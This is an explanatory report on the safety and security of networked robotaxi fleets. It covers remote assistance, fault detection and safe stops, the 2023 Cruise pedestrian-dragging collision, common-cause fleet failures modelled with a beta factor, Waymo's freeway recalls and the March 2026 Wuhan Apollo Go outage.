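# Hacking, software failure and remote supervision of networked self-driving vehicles

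## How a networked self-driving vehicle works and what it depends on

A robotaxi is a passenger vehicle for hire that drives itself. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver. Companies in the United States and China now run commercial fleets of hundreds or thousands of these cars. The cars in a fleet share most of their software and rely on mobile networks, company servers and a fairly small remote staff, so a single software fault or break-in can affect many cars at once. When one event makes many cars fail together, engineers call it a common-cause failure. How much harm such an event could do, and whether remote staff could stop it, depend first on what the car does itself and what it needs from outside.

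### One trip, from request to drop-off

Suppose a passenger in Phoenix uses a company's app to request a ride. The app sends the request to the backend, the company's servers that dispatch vehicles, store their data and send them commands. The backend picks a free car nearby and sends it the pickup point over the mobile network.

Once the car is moving, its onboard systems do nearly all of the driving. Cameras pick up colour, signs and traffic lights. Radar measures the distance and speed of objects, even in rain, and lidar builds a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings from reflected laser pulses. Waymo's cars carry all three, while Tesla's rely on cameras.

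The onboard computers turn this data into driving in four stages. Say a cyclist is riding towards a parked van. Perception software converts the raw sensor data into a list of objects, here a stationary van and a moving cyclist. Prediction software estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds; the cyclist will most likely swing out around the van. Planning software computes a path and a speed that leave the cyclist room. Control software translates the plan into steering, braking and power. Some newer designs merge several of these stages into one neural network that does the same work. In either case, the computers repeat the process many times a second. The driving computers are in the car mainly because waiting for a distant server would delay its reactions. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres each second, so it would travel about 7 metres during a half-second wait.

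The car also has to determine its position. Satellite positioning is typically accurate to a few metres under open sky and less accurate between tall buildings, which is too coarse for choosing a lane. Many robotaxis therefore compare a stored, detailed map with what their sensors detect, and use wheel rotation and motion sensors to fill gaps in the position data.

Halfway along the route, roadworks close the lane, and a worker waves traffic through on the wrong side of the cones. The ADS cannot interpret the scene, so it stops the car and sends a request for help. A remote employee checks the camera images and confirms that the car may pass. The car drives on, drops off the passenger and goes to a depot to charge. There it may receive an over-the-air update, which is new software that the company sends to its vehicles through a wireless network.

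### What the car can lose, and for how long

The table gives the usual arrangement for a car that carries its own ADS.

| Dependency | What happens if the car loses it in mid-trip |
|---|---|
| Sensors | The car needs them at every moment. Where their views overlap, the remaining sensors may suffice for a controlled stop. |
| Onboard computers and ADS software | The car needs them at every moment. A backup computer, where the maker fits one, can bring the car to a halt. |
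| Map | The copy on board keeps working, but it goes out of date as roads change. |
| Satellite positioning | The car can do without it for a while, as in a tunnel, if it can find its place on the map by other means. |
| Mobile network | The car can go on driving, but it cannot receive new instructions or remote help. |
| Backend | The car can usually finish the stretch it is on. Dispatch and changes of destination stop. |
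| Over-the-air updates | No trip needs one. A faulty update can still change the driving of every car that installs it. |
| Remote staff | The car does not need them until the ADS meets something it cannot resolve. Then it waits. |

A company can set stricter rules than these, such as programming its cars to pull over after a certain time without a connection. This limits how long a car can keep driving when nobody can reach it, but it also means that a network failure can halt the fleet.

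How much a vehicle depends on the network also varies with the kind of remote help its company uses. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) reports that Waymo and Zoox use remote staff to advise the ADS, while firms such as Vay, in Berlin, supply systems that let a person drive the vehicle from a distance. An advised car still drives itself, so it needs less bandwidth and can tolerate more latency, the delay between an event at one end of a connection and its arrival at the other. A remotely driven car needs a good connection the whole time, and patchy coverage splits the area where it can operate into what the paper calls "ODD-Islands". Hans works for Vay, so the paper's general preference for remote driving calls for some caution, but its point about the network is easier to accept because it runs against that interest.

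As part of a United States Senate inquiry, Senator Ed Markey wrote to the main self-driving vehicle companies in February 2026. Seven answered, all of which have remote staff: Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, Aurora, Motional, May Mobility and Nuro. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, Waymo reported about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. That is too few to watch every car continuously, so a Waymo car must do most of its driving alone. Network delays differed between the companies, apparently because each sets its own threshold for what is safe. None of the seven disclosed how often its remote staff step in, so an outsider cannot work out how long a car typically goes before it needs a person.

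### Automation levels, operating limits and the safe stop

The standard vocabulary for driving automation comes from J3016, a document by the engineering standards body SAE International. It defines Levels 0 to 5 by how much of the driving task a system performs on a sustained basis. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) summarises that task as steering and controlling speed, noticing and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others where necessary.

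A Level 2 system controls both steering and speed, but the human driver has to watch the road and be ready to correct the system at any moment. A Level 3 system does the driving, and a person in the car takes over on request. A Level 4 system does all the driving under the conditions it was built for and also handles its own failures, so the driver's seat can be empty. The term "automated driving system" (ADS) covers only Levels 3 to 5.

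The level describes who has to do what, so a Level 2 system may still drive very smoothly. Supervised miles are weaker evidence about the software, however, because the human may have prevented a crash. Tesla announced in December 2026 that its robotaxis had covered 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company had not made clear whether the total included supervised driving.

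An ADS's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to drive. The most visible limit is geographic. Waymo's service area covers more than 860 square kilometres around San Francisco and about 130 in Dallas, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026). Limits on weather or road type can also keep a car off a street inside the mapped area.

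When a Level 4 car leaves its domain or suffers a failure, its ADS has to bring it to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state for when it cannot continue the trip. It usually does this by slowing the car in a controlled way. Hans and Walter note that the ADS can often resume driving from that state, and that where it cannot, the car depends on outside support. Stopping can itself do harm, for instance in a fast lane or in front of a fire engine, and "minimal" means only the least bad option the system could find.

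### Monitoring, assisting and driving from a distance

Remote supervision is a convenient term for three activities carried out from a distance. In remote monitoring, people or software watch vehicles to notice trouble. In remote assistance, a person gives the ADS information or advice while it continues driving. In remote driving, a person steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle directly. At the roadworks in Phoenix, monitoring would be the alert that a car has stood still for too long. The employee who confirmed that the car could pass was giving assistance. If the employee had used a steering wheel at a desk to drive the car past the cones, that would have been remote driving.

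Assistance and driving are less distinct than these definitions imply. Hans and Walter list four forms of assistance: the helper may correct what the software has perceived, work out a path with it, set waypoints for it to follow, or prescribe a whole trajectory. A person who prescribes the trajectory decides nearly everything about the car's movement, although the ADS still works the pedals.

Standards bodies and researchers define the terms for remote supervision differently, as Shi and colleagues have documented. SAE defines remote assistance as help that is triggered by an event and lets a driverless trip continue. It avoids the word "teleoperation", saying that the literature uses it inconsistently. The 5G Automotive Association, an industry group, builds on SAE's definitions but speaks of "indirect" and "direct" control, and it includes choosing a new route. An informal United Nations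 document uses "remote management" to cover monitoring, assistance and driving, whereas a 2022 paper by Bogdoll and colleagues uses it only for tasks unrelated to driving, such as dispatch. SAE allows a remote driver to sit inside the vehicle, as long as the person is not in the driver's seat and does not use the built-in controls. Other definitions require the driver to be outside.

Most of this dispute is about terminology, but one gap matters in practice. A supervisor who sees a car heading into danger would want to order it to stop. That order does not fit SAE's definition of assistance well, because it does not help a trip continue, and it is hardly remote driving if the ADS does the braking. In 2025, Wolf and colleagues proposed a separate category, "remote intervention", for ordering a safe stop, switching off the ADS, releasing a car to start, and sounding the horn. The gap also affects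 how to interpret company statements. Waymo's statement that its agents do not directly control the vehicle rules out remote driving, but does not by itself establish whether an agent can order a moving car to stop.

### Fleets and operators in late 2026

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, leads the United States in paid driverless rides and in the number of cities it serves. Ramirez reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*, a Reuters item based on unnamed sources, that Waymo had 4,000 cars in 15 American cities in October 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of that year and 20,000 by the end of 2027. The 4,000 figure is plausible because Herger's September breakdown shows at least 3,600 cars in the ten largest areas, including over 1,200 in San Francisco and over 900 in Los Angeles. Roughly a third of the fleet was therefore in the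 San Francisco area.

The size of Tesla's fleet is less certain. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) reported 1,507 Tesla vehicles and 1,321 Waymo vehicles on the Texas register of automated vehicles on November 17. About half of the Teslas were Cybercabs, two-seaters without pedals or a steering wheel. But a registered car is not necessarily carrying riders. Herger's September figures show only about 500 Waymo cars in service in Texas. Growth in the autumn may explain part of the difference, and cars waiting to enter service probably explain some of the rest.

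The main operators in China are Baidu (through its Apollo Go service), Pony.ai and WeRide. Pony.ai had 2,768 vehicles at the end of September and aimed for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to wallstreet-online's *75 % mehr Umsatz*, which does not separate vehicles in China from those in the company's foreign projects. WeRide had about 1,000 robotaxis in China and 1,300 worldwide five months earlier, at the end of April, according to its *WRD 3.0 Becomes China’s First Four-Time Urban Intelligent Driving Champion* (2026).

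For Apollo Go, Baidu (2026) reported 30 cities and about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter, but no fleet total. If each car drove 200 kilometres a day, that distance would take around 1,850 cars, though this is only an order-of-magnitude guess. Counts differ even for a single city. In the same week of spring 2026, AFP's *Táxis-robôs param na China por aparente 'falha técnica', diz polícia* (2026) put Baidu's Wuhan fleet at more than 500 vehicles, while Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, put it at more than 1,000.

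### The same stop, by accident or by attack

Both articles were about an outage on the evening of March 31, 2026, when at least 100 Apollo Go cars stopped in the middle of Wuhan's roads and could not move. Singh reports that the doors opened, but some passengers hesitated to step out into heavy traffic and called the police. The police blamed a "system failure". As of late July, neither Baidu nor the government had published details of the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026).

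According to the police account, the Wuhan incident was a failure of safety, which is protection against accidental faults, rather than security, which is protection against deliberate attack. If an intruder had instead gained access to the backend and sent a stop command to the same 100 cars, the passengers would have experienced the same thing, and the remote staff might at first have seen no difference on their screens.

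The repair would differ, though. After an accidental fault, engineers find the error, correct it, test the correction and send it out. After an intrusion, they must also shut the intruder out, replace any passwords and keys he could have copied, and check that the update channel is still trustworthy before using it to send a fix. A company can estimate from past records how often a component fails by accident, but an attacker can choose when to act. He can wait for rush hour, or for a storm that has already stretched the remote staff, and can try again using what he learned from the first attempt.

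## Software faults in a single vehicle and the limits of the safe stop

Accidental faults in a single car differ most in how easily its onboard monitoring can detect them. A program or a whole computer may crash or freeze and stop producing output. A part may lose some of its function and leave clear evidence, as when a lidar unit stops sending data or mud covers a camera. Or the software may run normally on good data and still misjudge the scene, such as by predicting that a cyclist behind a parked van will wait when she is about to steer around it.

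*HALO* (Harder, Kulkarni and Behl, 2025) uses nearly the same division for a driverless racing car that can reach 175 mph (about 280 km/h). Node-health faults are programs that fail to run, data-health faults are bad or missing sensor data, and behavioural-safety faults are unsafe outputs from code that otherwise works.

### From the first alarm to the stop

A crashed program is the easiest fault to catch. Each program sends a short message, called a heartbeat, at a fixed interval, and each heartbeat resets a countdown called the watchdog timer. If the program crashes or freezes, the heartbeats stop, the timer reaches zero and a monitor raises an alarm. If the timer allows 0.3 seconds, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 4 metres before the alarm. A shorter limit would reduce that distance but cause false alarms whenever a busy computer ran slightly late, and a false alarm can mean a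 needless stop in traffic.

Detecting bad sensor data takes more checking. Monitoring software can test whether a sensor's messages arrive at the usual rate, whether the values are physically possible and whether they agree with other sensors. If three sensors measure the same thing, the software can use voting, which rejects a reading that disagrees with the other two. With only two sensors, it can detect a disagreement but can't tell which one is wrong. Harder and colleagues mostly could not use voting, because their car had too few sensors and the race rules forbade adding more. Their software switches to a more reliable source of data where it can, and stops the car if necessary.

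An alarm is of little use unless another system can take over, so makers of Level 4 cars usually duplicate the most critical parts, adding a second computer with its own power supply and a second means of braking and steering. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reduces this design to a detection function D, which checks the primary module P, and a trusted fallback module F. When D(P) = 1, meaning a fault or an intrusion, F takes control immediately.

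The handover to the backup computer can itself go wrong. If the backup takes control while the main computer is still sending commands, the brakes may receive conflicting commands. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of the field, notes that research on safety algorithms pays too little attention to failures in this handover.

A fallback planner then works out how to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. The review defines this mathematically: each type of fault has a set of acceptable states and, within it, a smaller set of minimal risk conditions, such as standing still on the shoulder. The planner must bring the car into the smaller set within a finite time while staying within the safety limits for that fault. The guarantee weakens when other people break the rules. For example, the stop may cause a crash if the driver behind is following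 too closely.

*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) argues against treating a car as simply working or broken, since some faults still let it drive with restrictions and others leave it able only to stop. Cruise, then the robotaxi company of General Motors (GM), ranked its cars' faults this way, on a scale that appears in an investigation Cruise (2024) filed with California's Public Utilities Commission.

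| Degraded state | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| DS1 | A harmless fault that needs servicing | Carries on for the rest of the shift |
| DS2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns for repair |
| DS3 | A fault that puts normal driving or the fallback at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road and waits for a field team |
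| DS4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually on the secondary system and steers clear of places such as junctions |
| DS5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

Cars with more serious faults stop in worse places. A car with a minor problem can reach a depot, while a car that has lost its main driving system stops in the traffic lane, where other drivers have to avoid it.

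### Errors that raise no alarm

All of these responses start with an alarm, but none is raised when the software misjudges a scene, because the heartbeats still arrive on time and the sensor values still look plausible. D(P) stays at 0, so the main system keeps control however badly it is driving. A second computer running the same software on the same data does not help, because it will make the same mistake.

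Aslam (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, criticises earlier research for mostly covering conventional control software and duplicate hardware, and for lacking the monitoring that machine-learning perception needs while the car is driving. Aslam proposes monitors that check the perception software on the road and trigger a reduced mode or a stop, and is particularly concerned with surroundings that the training did not cover. Such a monitor has a fair chance of flagging an unfamiliar scene but is less likely to catch a high-confidence mistake in a scene that looks ordinary.

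Harder and colleagues used no deep learning in their safety checks because they considered its inner workings too opaque for any guarantee. A simple rule, such as a minimum gap to the car ahead, is much easier to verify. But it protects only against the danger its author had in mind, and it still relies on the perception software to locate the car ahead.

The main defence against misjudgement is therefore testing before release. In Waymo's account of its safety methods, Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020) place fault detection in the hardware layer and address driving behaviour through hazard analysis, scenario tests and simulated deployments. This division is sensible, but the car can still misjudge situations that the tests missed.

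### The Cruise collision of October 2023

A collision in San Francisco on October 2, 2023 is the best-documented example. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Neither was disinterested. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and its published analysis has many redactions. As the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out, the law firm's clients also included GM, and its report omits GM's internal discussions. The findings that count against Cruise are therefore the more reliable.

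A Cruise car with no passengers and a human-driven Nissan pulled away side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian crossing the far side of the junction against the signal passed in front of the Cruise car, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph (35 km/h) and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did, at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and its left front wheel ran over her.

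By then, the Cruise software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision between them, but it checked those paths only for conflicts with the car's own route. Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might have hit the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the first collision.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the safety engineer Philip Koopman draws a harsher conclusion from the same analysis. He concludes that the car would have avoided contact if it had braked when she entered the lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. She was then about 6.6 metres ahead of the car, which was travelling at 18.4 mph. By a rough calculation, hard braking on a dry road would take about 4 metres, leaving about 0.3 seconds for the software and brakes to respond. A human driver typically needs about 1.5 seconds to respond even to an obvious hazard. Koopman is probably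 right that a computer could have stopped the car in time, though only just.

After the impact, the collision detection system made a second error by recording a side impact. It determined where an object had struck the car from the object's last tracked position. The pedestrian was by then so close that the lidar sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, and the stored track put her beside the car.

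According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company had programmed its cars to respond to a collision in two main ways. A car would either pull over out of traffic or stop where it was, depending on who was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. The car had labelled this collision a side impact, which triggered a pullover. It should still have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane. The car stood still for less than 0.1 seconds, then set off again and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

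Pulling over makes sense after a scrape between two cars, because a car stopped in a traffic lane could cause another collision, but it is the wrong response when somebody may be under the car. The Cruise car had just lost track of a pedestrian within a few feet of its bumper, and its left-hand camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. Exponent conceded that an attentive human driver would have known of an impact and investigated before driving on.

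Koopman argues that the car should at least have waited for approval from Cruise's remote staff, who connected within five seconds, but by then it was already moving. A short wait in San Francisco would have had almost no downside. Human approval doesn't guarantee safety either, though. In January 2026, a robotaxi in Austin passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant wrongly told it that the bus's signals were off (Koopman, 2026).

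An ordinary monitor for mechanical faults ended the dragging and limited the pedestrian's injuries, more or less by luck. The software had briefly detected her legs but never classified them. Her body resisted the car's motion, however, and the wheel-speed sensors recorded a growing mismatch between the left rear wheel and the others. The mismatch put the car into a degraded state 5.8 seconds after impact, and 3 seconds later it had stopped. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres), looking for a place to pull over.

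Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles that November and said its update would have kept the car stationary. It estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over 5 million miles in total, so road testing alone was unlikely to have exposed the flaw.

The same estimate is far less comforting for a large fleet. If 4,000 cars each drove 200 kilometres a day, they would cover 10 million miles in about 20 days and 100 million in about 200. The collision was not the only warning about pedestrians. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, had two reports of crashes involving pedestrians and found two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

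### What the safety standards ask

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the collision. It traced the dragging to a wrong inference about the impact, with the mislabelled map as a contributing factor. Safety engineers need more than one standard because a standard that covers only malfunctions does not address wrong inferences by working software.

ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. It requires developers to identify the hazards a malfunction could cause, rate each one, and build in safeguards to match. Typical safeguards include watchdogs and backup brakes.

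ISO 21448 applies when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation, which the standard calls a "functional insufficiency". Developers have to search for the conditions that expose such weaknesses and then reduce the remaining risk to a reasonable level. Koopman places the Cruise collision in this category.

UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the whole vehicle is acceptably safe in its intended use. The argument must cover both malfunctions and misjudgements.

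None of the three can supply a complete list of dangerous situations, and developers are tempted to dismiss whatever seems far-fetched. Cruise's chief executive reportedly called the collision an "edge case". Koopman applies that term to anything a machine-learning system's training has not sufficiently addressed, however common or rare people think it is. This definition is more useful because developers can investigate gaps in the training data but can only guess at what vehicles will encounter on the road.

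### When stopping does the harm

The San Francisco car moved when it should have stayed still, but city officials and emergency services more often complain about cars that stop in a bad place and stay there. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) compiles public accounts of such problems in a table of 11 entries, dated from 2022 to 2026. Five entries come from a single California State Assembly hearing in April 2024, and the rest come from local news reports and filings by San Francisco agencies.

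The survey sorts the entries by the part of the driving system that seems to have failed. Perception failures include driving through an emergency scene and into downed power lines. A typical planning failure occurred in Austin, where several cars pulled over in severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In one control failure, San Francisco police pulled over a car for driving without headlights, and the car moved forward again after the officer walked away.

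In 2026 a robotaxi stopped in the road near the scene of a fatal mass shooting in Austin and blocked an ambulance until emergency workers moved the car. The event would not appear in a count of crashes because there was no collision.

The collection is weak evidence of how often cars stop badly. The sample is admittedly small, and nothing in the method supports the stated hope that it is representative. The collection gives no mileage, so nobody can calculate a rate. Some entries describe repeated behaviour and others a single event. One concerns a delivery robot and four concern vehicles that moved when they should have stayed put, which leaves only six about road vehicles that stopped in the wrong place. The table does not include the much larger Wuhan stoppage.

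The classification is also partly guesswork, because public accounts seldom reveal what the software computed. Seven of the 11 entries fall into two classes. The survey's text attributes the harm in the Cruise collision to a sudden stop, but Exponent's analysis shows that the dragging began when the car moved off again. Still, the collection shows that bad stops happen in varied circumstances and that some cause problems for emergency crews.

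Tandon and colleagues want cars that can follow human instructions, such as a police officer's hand signals. One system they cite recognised traffic controllers' gestures in about 0.6 seconds, with almost 97% accuracy. It was tested under controlled conditions with a standard set of gestures, and smoke or a crowd would make the task much harder.

### Whether any stop should count

Part of the problem is how SAE's J3016 defines the minimal risk condition. The definition does not specify how much the stop must reduce the risk of a crash or where the car may stop so, read loosely, it covers almost any stationary car.

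Smith wants a minimum standard that a stop must meet to qualify. In a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2022), he recalled his earlier proposal to rank possible stopping places, from an active traffic lane, through narrow and wide shoulders, to a parking lot or the front of a hospital emergency department. An industry document, the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), similarly relates stopping behaviour to the surroundings and the state of the vehicle.

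Smith returned to the subject in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, after the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, when Waymo cars stood still in junctions and traffic lanes. He thinks a system counts as Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for remote assistance. If the car merely pauses in an active lane, in a way that a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 is arguably the right label. He did not know what Waymo's system does while it waits. He also regretted that the term may soon become "mitigated risk condition", presumably because "mitigated" implies an even weaker standard than "minimal".

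J3016 already contains part of the distinction he wants. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that the standard gives stopping in lane as an example of "failure mitigation", which it treats as different from reaching a minimal risk condition. The boundary is still hard to apply, because a car standing in a lane is also stable and stopped.

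They also distinguish a minimal risk condition from a "safe state", in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. A car can reach a minimal risk condition without being in a safe state. In earlier work, several of the same researchers simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on a city street and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking force and the following driver's reaction time, and judged the manoeuvre unsafe under their assumptions.

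The case for stopping when the software is uncertain is still strong. Halving a car's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter, and a stationary car cannot run anyone over. Stopping also gives remote staff time to look. Despite their criticism, Tandon and colleagues accept that a car with a mechanical failure or badly degraded sensors should stop as soon as possible.

A crude minimum standard could make matters worse. If regulators penalise every stop in a traffic lane, developers have a reason to keep a car moving until it reaches a better place to stop, even when it is damaged or its software cannot interpret the situation. Koopman suspects that this kind of pressure influenced Cruise's design, because the company had faced heavy criticism for cars that blocked streets.

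Smith's comparison with a human driver avoids most of this danger. A person who has just hit a pedestrian should stop at once and stay there, even in the middle of the road, and a person whose car has lost power may have to stop there too. Both stops would qualify by that test, but a long pause in a junction because the traffic lights are out would not.

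## Failures that stop a whole fleet at once

A car that stops in a junction blocks only that junction, and most drivers can find a way round it. If a hundred cars stop within minutes of one another, they block roads all over a city, and the company has to clear them with field staff hired for ordinary breakdowns. The chance of this happening depends much more on what the cars share than on how reliable each one is.

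### Common causes and the beta-factor model

Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, warn that common-cause failures can defeat redundancy. A nuclear power station may have three backup pumps, but one flood can disable all three. The nuclear industry led work on the problem, and the American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 contained the first guideline for modeling it.

The simplest method is the beta-factor model. It splits a vehicle's failure rate, λ, into two parts:

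- βλ is the rate of shared events, each of which hits every vehicle in the fleet.
- (1 − β)λ is the rate of failures that a vehicle suffers on its own.

Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 runs day and night and makes one unplanned stop per 1,000 hours, so λ = 0.001 per hour. If β is 1%, shared events occur at a rate of 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 per hour, and the whole fleet stops about once in 100,000 hours, or 11 years. The number of cars doesn't change this rate, because each shared event stops them all.

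Independent failures in the same fleet add up to about one stop an hour. Some hours will have three or four, but the chance of 100 or more in an hour is below 1 in 10¹⁵⁸. An engineer who sees 100 cars stop together can therefore rule out coincidence.

The average rate per vehicle gives no hint of this danger. Over 100,000 hours the fleet makes about 100,000 individual stops, and the one fleet-wide event contributes only 1,000 of them. Three fleets of any size could report the same reliability per car and still differ enormously:

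| β | Unplanned stops per car | Average time between fleet-wide stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | One per 1,000 hours | 114 years |
| 1% | One per 1,000 hours | 11 years |
| 10% | One per 1,000 hours | 14 months |

Crash rates per mile reveal even less, since they leave out blocked roads.

Making each car more reliable does not solve the problem either. If the company cuts independent failures to a tenth and leaves the shared causes alone, λ falls by almost 90% and β rises from 1% to about 9%, but the whole fleet still stops once in 11 years. If the fleet grows to 10,000 cars, fleet-wide stops are no more frequent in this model, but each one stops ten times as many cars.

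The 1% is only an assumption. Engineers have little operating data for estimating β for software, and a company that has never had a fleet-wide stop cannot conclude that its β is zero. The model is also crude because it treats every shared event as affecting the whole fleet, whereas many real ones affect only part of it. More elaborate methods, such as the multiple beta-factor model, allow for partial events. The model also assumes a constant rate, although the risk from a faulty update is highest just after its release.

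### A shared defect: Waymo on the freeway

A whole fleet can stop because of a problem in the cars' software, the backend or network, an update, or something outside the fleet. A software defect shared by every car rarely stops them all at the same time, because it affects a car only under certain conditions. Errors cluster where those conditions occur, and the whole fleet stops later, when the company or a regulator withdraws the cars.

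In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times, five of them on one day. On May 18, seven of its cars drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo estimated that all 3,871 recalled vehicles had the defect. The company concluded that its software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

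Waymo restricted freeway driving on May 19 and, between June 16 and June 29, sent out new software meant to improve recognition of construction zones and slow cars that might be in one. The company also let remote assistants do more to help a car that had entered a zone. It began resuming freeway operations on June 25, but *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) dates the return of freeway rides to late July. Waymo may have driven without paying passengers in between.

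Waymo's cars made the same kind of error again in the autumn. On November 5, three of them drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. A day later, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called Waymo's freeway operations an imminent hazard to public safety and barred its driverless cars from every freeway in the state from November 11. The DMV's ban covers both testing and passenger rides, and will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its other markets.

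Waymo filed two recalls on November 19, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One concerned cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, a fault Waymo was still working to repair. The other concerned junctions where a police officer directs traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), an enthusiast site's summary of the filings, puts the recalled fleet at 4,488 vehicles and lists eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. It traces the hand-signal recall to a crash on May 8. A car had obeyed an officer's signal to stop, but after passing traffic hid the officer, the car moved off and hit another vehicle.

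Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 closed-lane events, so they could have happened without changing its crash rate per mile. The company's claim to outperform human drivers on injuries is compatible with the DMV's decision, because the DMV was judging what could happen to a road crew if the fleet kept making the same mistake.

The repeated incidents are a reason to doubt quick software repairs. An update can reach thousands of cars in two weeks, but an incomplete repair leaves the remaining fault in every one of them. In a second example, Waymo described cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). All the affected cars had received new software by the time of the filing in December 2025. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that repair had failed,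 and most of the violations at issue came after the update.

### A lost backend: Wuhan, March 31, 2026

A failure in the backend or the network can stop cars much more abruptly. Such a failure probably caused the Apollo Go stoppage in Wuhan, although no authority has confirmed this.

Police began to receive calls about stationary Apollo Go cars at about 8:57 p.m., according to a police statement reported in Zhang's *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (2026). The cars stood on main roads and elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing. Firstpost's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure'* (2026) cites a video in which a traffic officer gives a figure of at least 100 vehicles, which is not in the police statement.

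*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that a car carrying Lu Guanggu, a passenger who spoke to Jiemian News, stopped on an elevated stretch of the Third Ring Road. Customer service did not answer his repeated calls, and after about 30 minutes an automated voice in the car announced a "network issue". HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* describes a Mr Lu, apparently the same man, whose car drove itself to the hard shoulder at around 10 p.m. He left at around 11 p.m., after the police and an Apollo Go driver arrived.

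HK01 reported that he waited almost two hours before the car moved, but the two hours probably cover his whole wait, from about 9 to 11 p.m. Otherwise, the car would have stopped soon after 8 p.m., nearly an hour before the first call to the police.

FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes a passenger who saw an on-screen message promising staff within five minutes. When nobody had come after ten, he pressed the SOS button, reached an employee within seconds, was told there was a network fault, and walked away from the car. Another passenger pressed the emergency button several times without success and called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

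TechNode reported multiple rear-end collisions with the stationary cars, but the police did not mention collisions and reported no injuries. Officers and Apollo Go staff went from car to car to get people out and towed vehicles away. They had reached every stranded passenger by the early hours of April 1.

It is unclear what share of the fleet stopped. The counts already mentioned put the Wuhan fleet as high as 1,000 vehicles or more, but 星岛头条's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026) gives only about 400. If 100 cars stopped, that was between a tenth and a quarter of the total. The simple beta-factor model assumes that a shared event hits every car, so it does not fit such a case well.

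### What is known about the cause

The police statement's preliminary finding was a "system failure", which could describe almost any technical fault. According to FintecDaily, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised on April 2 to publish the findings of an inquiry. No such report seems to have appeared. Apollo Go's customer service told passengers about a network problem, but the company had still not disclosed the cause by September 5.

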